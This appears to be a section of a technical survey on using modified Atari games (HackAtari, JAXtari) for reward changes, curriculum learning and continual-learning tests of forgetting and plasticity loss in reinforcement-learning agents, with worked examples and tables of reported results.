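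The Seaquest modification is closer to a pacifist reward than the ChatGPT code. But an agent can avoid penalties by doing nothing, so firing fewer shots would not show that it had learned to rescue divers. Similarly, a Freeway agent can avoid the cars by keeping its chicken on the pavement, but then it never crosses the road.

Clipping can also change what these modifications reward. In Gravitar, the "sharpshooter" modification takes away 100 points for each shot and gives 500 for each enemy killed. With the full values, an agent breaks even when one shot in five kills an enemy. The training setup that Delfosse and colleagues used for JAXtari clips rewards to −1, 0 or +1. If the shot and the kill fall in different steps, every shot must then kill an enemy for the agent to break even, so it might reasonably stop shooting. Scaling the rewards down without clipping them would preserve the intended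 balance.

The JAXtari paper does not report training agents on any of these new rewards. Researchers could test adaptation by continuing to train the original agent on one of them and comparing it with an agent trained on the same reward from scratch. In Kangaroo, the original agent may have a head start because it can already move and avoid coconuts.

Earlier training could also slow the agent's learning. PPO uses estimates of future reward to judge the agent's actions, and these estimates would still reflect the old reward at first. The agent may also have become so consistent in punching monkeys that it rarely tries climbing, and it cannot learn that reaching the joey earns more reward until it gets there. Recording how often it reaches each floor during retraining would help show whether it lacks the skill to reach the joey or has stopped exploring.

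## Easier versions as a curriculum

Curriculum learning changes what an agent practises first, often so that it can find a reward it would otherwise miss. Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, define it as ordering an agent's experience so that it performs better, or learns faster, on a final task. Their example is Quick Chess, in which children start with only pawns on a small board and add pieces until they are playing full chess. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), curricula have not been popular in AI because well-sorted tasks are hard to find. HackAtari and JAXtari make it simple to produce easier tasks, but researchers still have to work out which ones help.

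### Why random play rarely crosses the road

In Freeway, the agent earns no reward until the chicken has crossed all ten lanes, and cars keep knocking it back. According to *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), a random policy will almost surely earn no reward in 100,000 frames. C51 learns by comparing the returns that follow different actions, so if every return is zero, it can't learn that moving up is better.

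Frame skipping makes a lucky crossing more likely. Suppose the chicken moves one unit per frame and the agent chooses up, down or stay with equal probability. If each choice lasts k frames, the chicken's typical distance from its starting point after T frames, ignoring cars and the edges of the screen, is:

distance ≈ √(2kT / 3)

A game lasts 2 minutes 16 seconds, or 8,160 frames. The chicken's typical distance is about 74 units with a new choice on every frame and about 148 with a choice on every fourth frame, because it then keeps going in one direction for longer. In the HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues say that removing frame skipping makes rewards slightly rarer, but the change was enough to stop C51 from learning the game.

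### The 2024 Freeway experiment

Stopping the cars solved this problem, because random movement then sometimes took the chicken all the way across. Delfosse and colleagues first trained the C51 agents for seven million steps with the cars stopped, and the agents learned to reach the top. They then trained the agents for three million steps with the cars moving, and the agents learned to avoid the cars.

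The second stage probably worked because the first skill still earned points. An agent that mostly moves up gets hit by moving cars but completes some crossings, so it can learn from the difference between good and bad attempts.

The paper's main control is direct training on the full game without frame skipping, which failed. Those agents apparently had the usual ten million steps, the same total as the two stages together, so extra practice does not explain the result. A firm claim about the curriculum would need more comparisons:

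- **Other orders.** Some agents should train on the full game first, or on a random mixture of both versions.
- **Other switching points.** The agents found rewards in the first million steps, so seven million may have been more than they needed.
- **Simpler remedies.** Ordinary frame skipping already lets C51 learn Freeway. Making an agent favour "up" for long stretches also works, as *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* reports.

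*Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) shows why it is useful to test several orders. The experimenters rearranged the six segments of the game's first level and trained agents on each arrangement. Agents won 94.7% of the time with the original order, 48.5% with the reverse order and 89.0% on average over ten random orders. Most random orders did nearly as well as the original, which would have looked exceptional if compared only with the reverse. Rearranging the segments also changes the level the agent has to finish, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of training order.

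### When an easier version helps

Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on other easier versions to see what skills they would learn. Some runs succeeded and others failed completely.

| Easier version | How the agent can still score | Result of training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Frostbite, no enemies | Jumping on ice and collecting fish, as before | Learned to collect ice blocks and fish |
| Frostbite, still ice | The same jumps, onto ice that does not move | Learned to collect ice blocks while avoiding enemies |
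| Seaquest, unlimited oxygen | Shooting enemies, or surfacing with divers | Learned to shoot more enemies and to surface with divers |
| Kangaroo, no dangers, random starting floor | Reaching the joey, sometimes from close by | Learned to reach the joey |
| Kangaroo, no dangers, normal start | Mainly by climbing the whole level | Scored 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | Mainly by climbing the whole level | Scored 0 |
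| Seaquest, no enemies | Only by surfacing with six divers | Did not learn |

The two Kangaroo versions are the most informative pair, because they differ only in where the player starts.

An agent's chance of earning a reward in a game is roughly:

P(reward) = P(surviving long enough) × P(doing what earns the reward, having survived)

Removing the barrels from Donkey Kong raises the first factor, but the second stays close to zero because an untrained agent will not climb to the top by chance. This change also removes the points for jumping over barrels, which an agent can earn much sooner than it can reach the top. Removing the enemies from Seaquest has the same drawback.

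These cases suggest that when rewards are rare, an easier version helps only if it makes the agent's current behaviour more likely to earn reward. How easy people find a version is a poor guide to whether it will help agents. In Donkey Kong without barrels, people reached the 50,000-point cap, but the agents learned nothing.

The rule comes from a handful of games and explains results that were already known. An experimenter could use it to make predictions by running random play on a variation before training and counting the rewards. The count needs to cover many games, because random play averaged 0 over 30 games of Freeway with aligned cars, yet PPO agents with frame skipping learned that version well.

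The agent must find reward in the easier version, and the skill it learns there must also be useful in the full game. An agent trained on Seaquest with unlimited oxygen, for example, might drown in the original before it learned to surface for air. Of these runs, only those on Freeway test whether the skill is useful in the full game. Delfosse and colleagues suggest merging the two Frostbite skills into one agent but do not report doing so.

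### Measuring the benefit

Narvekar and colleagues describe several ways to compare an agent that followed a curriculum with one that trained only on the final task. The initial advantage, or "jumpstart", is the difference in score when the first agent begins the final task. Time to threshold is how long each agent takes to reach a chosen score. Final performance compares the two at the end of training. (They also list the total reward collected along the way.)

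Each comparison can ignore the cost of the easier stage or count it. Narvekar and colleagues call the first option weak transfer and the second strong transfer. For a Freeway curriculum of seven million easy steps and three million full ones, the comparisons would be:

| Measure | Ignoring the easy stage | Counting the easy stage |
|---|---|---|
| Initial advantage | Compare with an untrained agent | Compare with an agent that has had seven million steps on the full game |
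| Time to threshold | Count steps on the full game only | Count steps in both stages |
| Final score | Give both agents three million steps on the full game | Give both agents ten million steps in total |

Whether the easy stage's training steps are counted can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the curriculum agent reaches 20 crossings one million steps after the cars start moving, and a directly trained agent needs five million. The curriculum looks five times as fast if the easy stage is left out, but it is slower if that stage took seven million steps and they are included. In the 2024 experiment, direct training failed, so the curriculum does better under either count. Neither count includes the work of designing the easier version, which is hard to measure.

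In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, agents trained for 200 million steps on the default versions of three games, then for ten million on each variation. In most cases they beat new agents that trained on the variation alone for ten million steps. On Freeway's built-in modes, however, the new agents also learned to play well, which suggests that training on the default game first was not essential.

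Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024), in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, measured the benefit over the whole of training on a new mode:

forward transfer = (A − B) / (1 − B)

Forward transfer is (A − B) / (1 − B), where A is the average success rate during training for an agent with earlier practice and B is the rate for an agent starting from scratch. If A is 0.7 and B is 0.2, forward transfer is 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63. PPO agents that learned the Freeway modes one after another averaged 0.64, which is a large benefit, though the measure does not count the training needed for the earlier modes.

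The direction of transfer also mattered. When Malagón and colleagues trained agents on another mode before the default game, only one mode helped, and the rest slowed learning. Most of these modes have heavier or faster traffic than the default, so the agents were mostly moving from a harder game to an easier one.

### Starting closer to the goal

A curriculum can also change where the agent starts without changing the rules. Moving the player's starting position changes only the decision process's starting distribution p, whereas stopping the cars changes its transition rule T.

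The classic Atari example is Montezuma's Revenge. To earn the first reward, a key, the player must climb down two ladders and a rope, jump over a skull and climb another ladder. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) note that random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. They recorded one game and started their agent near the end of it. Whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the recorded score from that point on, they moved the starting point earlier in the game.

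A toy problem shows why starting with easier versions helps. Suppose the agent must make N correct choices in a row, each between two actions, and a mistake sends it back to the start. Random play needs about 2^N steps to succeed once. If the agent starts one choice from the end, then two, and so on, it needs about N steps to learn each of the N choices, or about N² in all. For N = 20, that is about 400 steps instead of about a million.

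The trained agent scored 74,500, beating the recording's 71,500 and every result published by then. It needed about 50 billion frames, 250 times the usual 200 million, and its score fell to 10,000 with sticky actions. The method worked much less well on Gravitar and Pitfall!. Salimans and Chen found that moving the starting point back gradually was essential, and they got better results by adjusting it to the agent's progress than by following a fixed schedule. But training took so much computation that they could not check how consistent the result was across runs.

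Changing the start lets the agent practise the real game throughout. An agent trained with stopped cars has to learn later that cars can hit it, while one that starts halfway across the road meets moving cars from the beginning. But someone must supply useful starting states. In Kangaroo, Delfosse and colleagues combined the random starting floor with the removal of dangers, so it is unclear whether the new start would have been enough by itself. Training from random floors with the monkeys and coconuts left in would test this.

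Starting near the end can also make training scores misleading. In *Where It Breaks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play a text version of Pac-Man through seven stages with different mazes, goals and numbers of ghosts. At the last stage, the model began some games from states saved shortly before earlier deaths. In one batch, it won all 192 training games. But 96 of the 132 restarts at that stage had at most 15 of the 118 pellets left to collect, and 48 had one.

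On full games, a more realistic measure, the model cleared 81% of attempts on eight mazes kept out of training, up from 0% before training. Comparing it with the untrained model cannot show how much the order of the stages contributed to this gain. Two earlier versions of the trained model, which had cleared 80% and 64% of these games, failed all 96 attempts at a larger maze with 192 pellets. Wang and colleagues had also found that small changes in the restart position could make the remaining task much easier, which makes such a curriculum hard to calibrate.

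### Automatic curricula

Other methods differ mainly in how they find the starting states. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) gives several examples. Reverse Curriculum Generation (2017) works outwards from the goal, Go-Explore returns to states it has already discovered, and JSRL uses a second policy to guide the agent to its starting point.

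*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) removed the need for a human recording on Atari. Its program runs several copies of the game and makes random moves in each for a few steps at a time. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the highest-scoring surviving copy, choosing the least familiar state if several are tied. The most successful routes then serve as demonstrations. An agent starts training near the end of a route and starts from earlier points as it masters each part, much as in the 2018 method.

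This search needed about a tenth as many game steps as methods that reward agents for novelty. The trained agents beat the previous records for methods without game-specific knowledge by a wide margin on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture. Success on Pitfall!, where Salimans and Chen had struggled, suggests that the backward curriculum can work on more games when it has better routes or training. But the method relies on saving and restoring game states, which is easy in an emulator but often impractical for a physical robot.

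These automatic methods choose starting positions in the original game. Choosing among altered rules is a separate problem, and Delfosse and colleagues list curriculum generation as future work for JAXtari. JAXtari's speed would at least make the missing controls quick to run. They report that agents learning from pixels train for 100 million steps in under an hour, so ten different orders with three seeds each and ten million steps per run would take under three hours on one GPU. Retesting the agents on the easier versions at the end would add little time and would show whether they had kept their earlier skills.

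## Sequences of versions as a test of forgetting

To measure forgetting, an experimenter has to train the agent on a second version of a game and then return it to the first. A zero-shot drop, such as PPO's loss to the lazy enemy in Pong, is not forgetting, because the agent's network has not changed.

Delfosse and colleagues did not report how the agents trained on the Freeway curriculum played when the cars stopped again, so the results do not show whether the agents forgot. The title of the HackAtari paper presents the software as a tool for continual reinforcement learning, in which an agent must learn a series of tasks without losing its earlier skills, but none of the 2024 experiments retests agents on an earlier version. In the JAXtari paper of 2026, Delfosse and colleagues list continual-learning protocols as future work. The nearest evidence comes from sequences of a game's built-in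 modes, sequences of unrelated Atari games, and altered versions of CoinRun.

### The score matrix

After each training stage in such a sequence, researchers can test the agent on every version, including any it has not trained on yet. They can record the results in a matrix, where S(i, j) is the average score on version j after stage i. The matrix below uses invented numbers for an agent that trains on the original Pong, then on Lazy Enemy, then on the original again.

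| Tested after | Original | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | −21 | −21 |
| Stage 1, original | 18 | −15 |
| Stage 2, lazy enemy | 6 | 17 |
| Stage 3, original again | 19 | 14 |

A zero-shot drop is a difference within a row, such as the fall from 18 to −15 after stage 1. Forgetting is a difference within a column, such as the fall from 18 to 6 between stages 1 and 2. If the agent trains on version j in stage j, and N is the last stage so far, the usual measures are:

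- **Forgetting:** S(j, j) − S(N, j). After stage 2, the agent has forgotten 18 − 6 = 12 points of the original game.
- **Backward transfer:** S(N, j) − S(j, j), the same difference with the sign reversed. Here it is −12. A positive value would mean that later training had improved play on the earlier version.
- **Forward transfer:** the benefit of earlier training for a later version. A simple measure is S(j − 1, j) minus the score of an untrained network, here −15 − (−21) = 6. The studies below compare whole learning curves instead, so they also count faster learning.
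- **Plasticity loss:** the score of a new network after the same amount of training on version j, minus S(j, j). If a new network reached 18 against the lazy enemy, the experienced agent's 17 would be one point short.

A single shortfall of this last kind could come from a poor starting point, because habits from the previous version may interfere with learning the new one. Plasticity loss is the more likely explanation if the shortfall grows as the agent goes through more stages.

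The return visit in stage 3 helps show how much skill the agent kept, which can't be judged from the drop to 6 alone. If the agent gets back to 18 points in far fewer steps than it first needed, it had kept most of its skill despite the lower score. A good test therefore records both the score before retraining starts and the number of steps to recover.

### Why training on one version damages another

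A network uses the same weights for every version it plays. Training on a new version changes those weights to reduce errors on that version, with no data from the old version to correct changes that worsen play there.

A toy Pong agent with one weight, k, makes this concrete. Suppose it moves its paddle by k × (ball height − paddle height). In the original game the best value is k = 1. In a version with the joystick directions reversed, the best value is k = −1. Take the errors on the two versions to be (k − 1)² and (k + 1)². Training on the reversed version with a learning rate of 0.1 repeats this update:

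k ← k − 0.1 × 2(k + 1)

k starts at 1 and falls to 0.6, 0.28, 0.02 and −0.18. After the fourth update, the paddle would already move away from the ball in the original game.

A real network has many weights and may be able to keep two behaviours apart. For a small update on version B, the change in the error on version A is approximately:

change in error on A ≈ −η × (g_A · g_B)

Here η is the learning rate, and g_A and g_B are the gradients, the directions in which the errors on A and B rise fastest. Practice on B also improves play on A if the gradients point the same way, and damages it if they point in opposite directions.

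### Similar versions with opposite best actions

How much an agent forgets when it moves between two similar versions depends on whether they require the same actions. Following the ball works in both the original Pong and Lazy Enemy, so an agent that learns to do so need not forget either. Reversing the joystick leaves the pictures the same but makes the opposite command correct. The usual agent sees four frames but not its own past commands, so it can't tell which version it is playing, and no fixed policy can play both well. By contrast, frames from Boxing and the racing game Enduro look so different that a network could, in principle, respond to each separately.

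Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define the distance between two tasks by how much their best policies differ, or by how much the best achievable future rewards differ. They define forgetting between two tasks in a similar way:

forgetting = Σ_s μ_old(s) × d(π_new(s), π_old(s))

Here μ_old(s) is how often the old policy visits state s, and d measures how much the new and old policies' choices differ there. The definition weights states by the old policy's visits because the new policy may no longer reach the states that used to matter. Reversing the joystick is a very large change by this definition, even though the screen is identical.

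However, the formula measures changes in behaviour, and some of those don't lower the score. A Freeway agent that learns to pause below a different lane, but crosses just as often, would count as having forgotten something. Experimenters still need the score matrix to find out whether the change affects the score.

If this reasoning is right, versions that look nearly identical but have opposite best actions should interfere with each other most. The experiments below do not test this prediction, because they do not compare pairs of versions whose best actions agree with equally similar-looking pairs whose best actions differ.

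### Three remedies

Elastic weight consolidation makes important weights harder to change. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017) and tested it on Atari games in sequence. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = loss on new version + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier version, Fᵢ estimates how much the earlier behaviour depends on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty should suit Lazy Enemy, because success in the original Pong hardly depends on whether the agent follows the ball or the opposing paddle. The agent would therefore be free to change how much it relies on each. The penalty cannot resolve a direct conflict between versions. In the reversed-joystick example, with λF = 2, the combined error is (k + 1)² + (k − 1)², which is smallest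 at k = 0, where the paddle never moves.

Replay mixes stored experience from earlier versions into later training. *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) uses half of a fixed memory of about 524,000 observations for the most recent experience. The other half holds a random sample of everything so far, in 512 stretches of 512 observations. This sample would include about 85 stretches from each of six games, but only about ten from each of 50 versions of a game. PPO cannot simply reuse stored experience this way, because it needs fresh data from its current policy. Sun and colleagues instead store examples of what the agent did in each mode and train a second network to imitate them.

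Some methods leave the weights learned on earlier tasks unchanged and train other weights for each new task. Progressive networks freeze the existing network after each task and add a new one that can use its internal layers, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks. CompoNet, from Malagón and colleagues, passes only the earlier modules' choices of action to the new module, which can adopt or correct them, and its size grows in proportion to the number of tasks. PackNet keeps a single network but reserves a share of its weights for each task, so the number of tasks must be known in advance. An agent trained with any of these methods cannot forget an earlier version, provided that it is told which version it is playing and therefore which weights to use.

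### Modes of Space Invaders and Freeway in sequence

In 2024, Malagón and colleagues trained PPO agents on a sequence of ten Space Invaders modes and a separate sequence of seven Freeway modes, for a million steps per mode. Some of the paper's tables list eight Freeway tasks. Changes in the Space Invaders modes include moving shields, bombs that zigzag or fall faster, and aliens that briefly disappear. The team measured the share of games in which an agent reached a set score, then averaged this over all the modes at the end of the sequence.

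In March 2026, Sun and colleagues used the same modes and also trained for a million steps per mode. They may have scaled the scores differently, so it is safer to compare scores within each study than between the two.

| Method | Space Invaders, 2024 | Freeway, 2024 | Space Invaders, 2026 | Freeway, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network for each mode | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| One network, trained on each mode in turn | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
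| The same, with a copy saved after each mode | 0.99 | 0.81 | not tested | not tested |
| Progressive networks | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| PackNet | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| CompoNet | 0.99 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| Fast and meta learners | not tested | not tested | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The second and third rows give the clearest measure of forgetting. In the 2024 study, they came from the same training and differed only in whether the team tested the final network on every mode or tested each mode with the copy saved after training on it. The gap is 0.55 in Space Invaders and 0.66 in Freeway. The network could not yet have forgotten the last mode, so the average loss over the other nine Space Invaders modes was about 0.61. This loss occurred even though the modes share their objective and most of their graphics.

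Two details of the setup affect the size of this loss. Malagón and colleagues replaced the network's output layer at the start of each mode, which caused some of the forgetting because the final network no longer had the layer that had chosen its actions in earlier modes. The measure is also coarse because it depends on a pass mark. In the default Space Invaders mode the pass mark was 341 points, so a fall from 1,000 points to 400 would not count as forgetting, but a fall from 345 to 335 would.

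The 2026 method uses two networks. The fast learner trains on the current mode. The meta learner then trains on 20,000 stored examples from each mode so far, about 2% of the training data. When a new mode arrives, the system briefly tests the fast learner, the meta learner and an untrained network, and uses the results to choose how to begin. The final averages of 0.96 and 0.90 come from the meta learner alone, so one network retained nearly all the modes.

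Sun and colleagues did not compare the meta learner with saved copies, which did about as well in Space Invaders in the 2024 study. The meta learner's main advantage over saved copies is therefore that it does not need a separate network for each mode. It did not clearly help agents learn new Space Invaders modes, as its forward transfer was 0.63, compared with 0.65 for a single network trained on each mode in turn.

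The study reports forgetting for MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari-style games, but not for the Atari modes. Each MinAtar sequence had seven stages drawn at random from three games. Forgetting, in units of the spread between methods, was 0.72 for the meta learner and 1.26 for ordinary continued training. Because the games recur, an agent may practise a game again late in the sequence, which can hide what it forgot after an earlier visit.

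### Unrelated games, and low forgetting with low scores

Alyahya and colleagues trained agents on six different games in turn: Ms. Pac-Man, Boxing, Crazy Climber, Frostbite, Seaquest and Enduro. They compared their method, ARROW, with two others that had the same amount of memory. One was DreamerV3, which ARROW is based on. It learns a model of the game and trains its policy inside that model, but keeps only recent experience. The other was a version of soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns a policy without such a model.

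On their scale, 0 is random play and 1 is the score of an ARROW agent trained on that game alone. The table gives medians over five runs.

| Method | Forgetting, first order | Final average, first order | Forgetting, reversed order | Final average, reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARROW | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| DreamerV3 | 2.26 | −0.03 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| SAC | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

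In the reversed order, SAC forgot the least of the three, but its final average was no better than random play. It had barely learned the games, so it had little to forget. Forgetting is therefore only informative alongside the scores. For example, an agent that reaches a score of 0.2 on a game and loses all of it forgets 0.2, while one that reaches 1 and falls to 0.7 forgets 0.3 but is still far better at the game.

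DreamerV3's forgetting can exceed 1 because it sometimes scored well above the reference before losing the skill, especially in Frostbite. Reversing the order of the versions cut its forgetting by more than half, though its final average stayed close to zero. A single order can therefore give a misleading figure for how much an agent forgets.

ARROW retained earlier games better but learned new ones more slowly than it would have from scratch. Its forward transfer was −0.19 in the first order, compared with 0.61 for DreamerV3. When the team raised the long-term share of the memory from 25% to 50% and then 75%, forgetting in the first order fell from 0.34 to 0.12 and then 0.02, but forward transfer also fell, from −0.09 to −0.19 and then −0.47. The pattern was less regular in the reversed order, and the team describes the differences as about as large as those between runs.

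The agents did not receive the name of the game, although the experimenters scaled each game's rewards beforehand so that no game would dominate.

The same paper includes a sequence of altered versions of CoinRun, which is not an Atari game. The changes build up from a missing background to simpler artwork and finally a camera that no longer follows the player. DreamerV3 forgot much less here, 0.42 in the first order and 0.34 in reverse. ARROW forgot 0.15 in the first order and nothing in reverse, where its scores on earlier versions rose slightly. The player's task was the same throughout, so these results fit the idea that similar versions do little harm when the best actions agree, but they cannot show what happens when the best actions conflict.

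### Losing the ability to learn

An agent can also become worse at learning. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) cycled agents through sequences of Atari games, for two billion interactions in some experiments. The agents gradually lost the ability to learn good policies, even for games they had played before.

The team found that fewer and fewer of the network's units were active. In these networks, a unit whose weighted sum is negative outputs zero and passes back no gradient. If this happens for every input, the weights feeding the unit stop changing and ordinary training cannot revive it. The team gave each unit two outputs, one for positive sums and one for negative sums, so that one of them is always active, and this helped the agents keep learning.

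In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept networks able to learn by continually resetting a small fraction of their least-used units. Resetting the whole network before each task is simpler, but Sun and colleagues point out that it discards knowledge that could speed up learning. Their method resets only when an untrained network looks like a better starting point. In the MinAtar sequences, it chose the meta learner 95.1% of the time when the agent had already encountered the game.

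ARROW's experiments contain a possible sign of plasticity loss. In one set of runs, the agents visited all six games twice, with half the usual training on each visit. DreamerV3 finished its second visits at 73% of the level it had reached on its first, despite twice as much total practice. Comparing it with new networks trained for the same time would show whether DreamerV3 had become slower to learn. ARROW finished at 245% of its first-visit level, but Alyahya and colleagues acknowledge that the first visits may have been too short.

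The mode sequences show no such decline. The copies saved during the 2024 Space Invaders runs succeeded in 99% of games on average, so the network was still learning new modes at the end. But the whole sequence lasted only ten million steps, and resetting the output layer may have helped.

### Testing altered games in sequence

A basic test needs two versions, A and B, and both orders: A, B, A and B, A, B. Suppose each stage lasts ten million steps and the experimenter tests the agent on both versions throughout. The opening stage of each order also shows how well a new network learns that version, which is the comparison needed for plasticity loss. Two further controls deal with the total amount of training:

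- **More of the same version.** After the first stage, a copy of the agent continues on A while the other trains on B. If both lose points on A, training on B is not the cause.
- **A random mixture.** A new agent trains on both versions in random order for 20 million steps. If it plays both well, the network has room for both skills, and any forgetting comes from learning them one after the other.

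With both orders and both starting versions, this takes 100 million steps per seed, or less than an hour of training in JAXtari.

The experimenter should also run the test with and without an input that identifies the version. With that input, an agent could keep a separate network for each version, so a more complicated method is worthwhile only if it saves memory or learns faster.

For a visual change, the sequence could be ordinary Breakout, Breakout with a red paddle and ball, and ordinary Breakout again. The agent should not need to be told which version it is playing, because it can tell from the picture, provided the two versions still differ after the frames are converted to greyscale. Testing the agent on a third colour that was kept out of training would show whether it had learned to ignore colour or had only learned two particular colours.

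Changes to the game's behaviour could test the prediction about similarity. One pair would be the original Pong and Lazy Enemy, since a single policy can play both. The other would be the original and a version with a reversed joystick, made by swapping two commands before they reach the game. Telling the agent which version it is playing should matter much more for the reversed joystick. JAXtari's three speeds for Atlantis would allow a more gradual comparison, in which a separate agent for each of the other speeds switches from the normal speed to that speed and back.

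The missing curriculum experiment is to test the Freeway agents with stopped cars again after they have learned the full game. It should use frame skipping so that agents trained only on the full game also learn it and can serve as a baseline. If the curriculum agents do no better than the baseline when the cars are stopped, they have probably kept little that was specific to the first stage. Some loss on an easy version may be acceptable. In Seaquest, for example, an agent that has learned to surface for air will waste time doing so when oxygen is unlimited again.

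Reward changes need the most care, because the two versions of the game can look and behave identically. If an agent learns the original Kangaroo and then a version that penalises punching monkeys, its score under the original reward should fall. This drop alone doesn't show forgetting, because an agent that had learned the new objective perfectly would show it too. The fair test of memory is to tell the agent which reward applies, then count both punches and completed levels under each. If the agent can't be told, the experimenter can resume training on the original reward and compare the time the agent takes to recover with the time a new network takes to learn.
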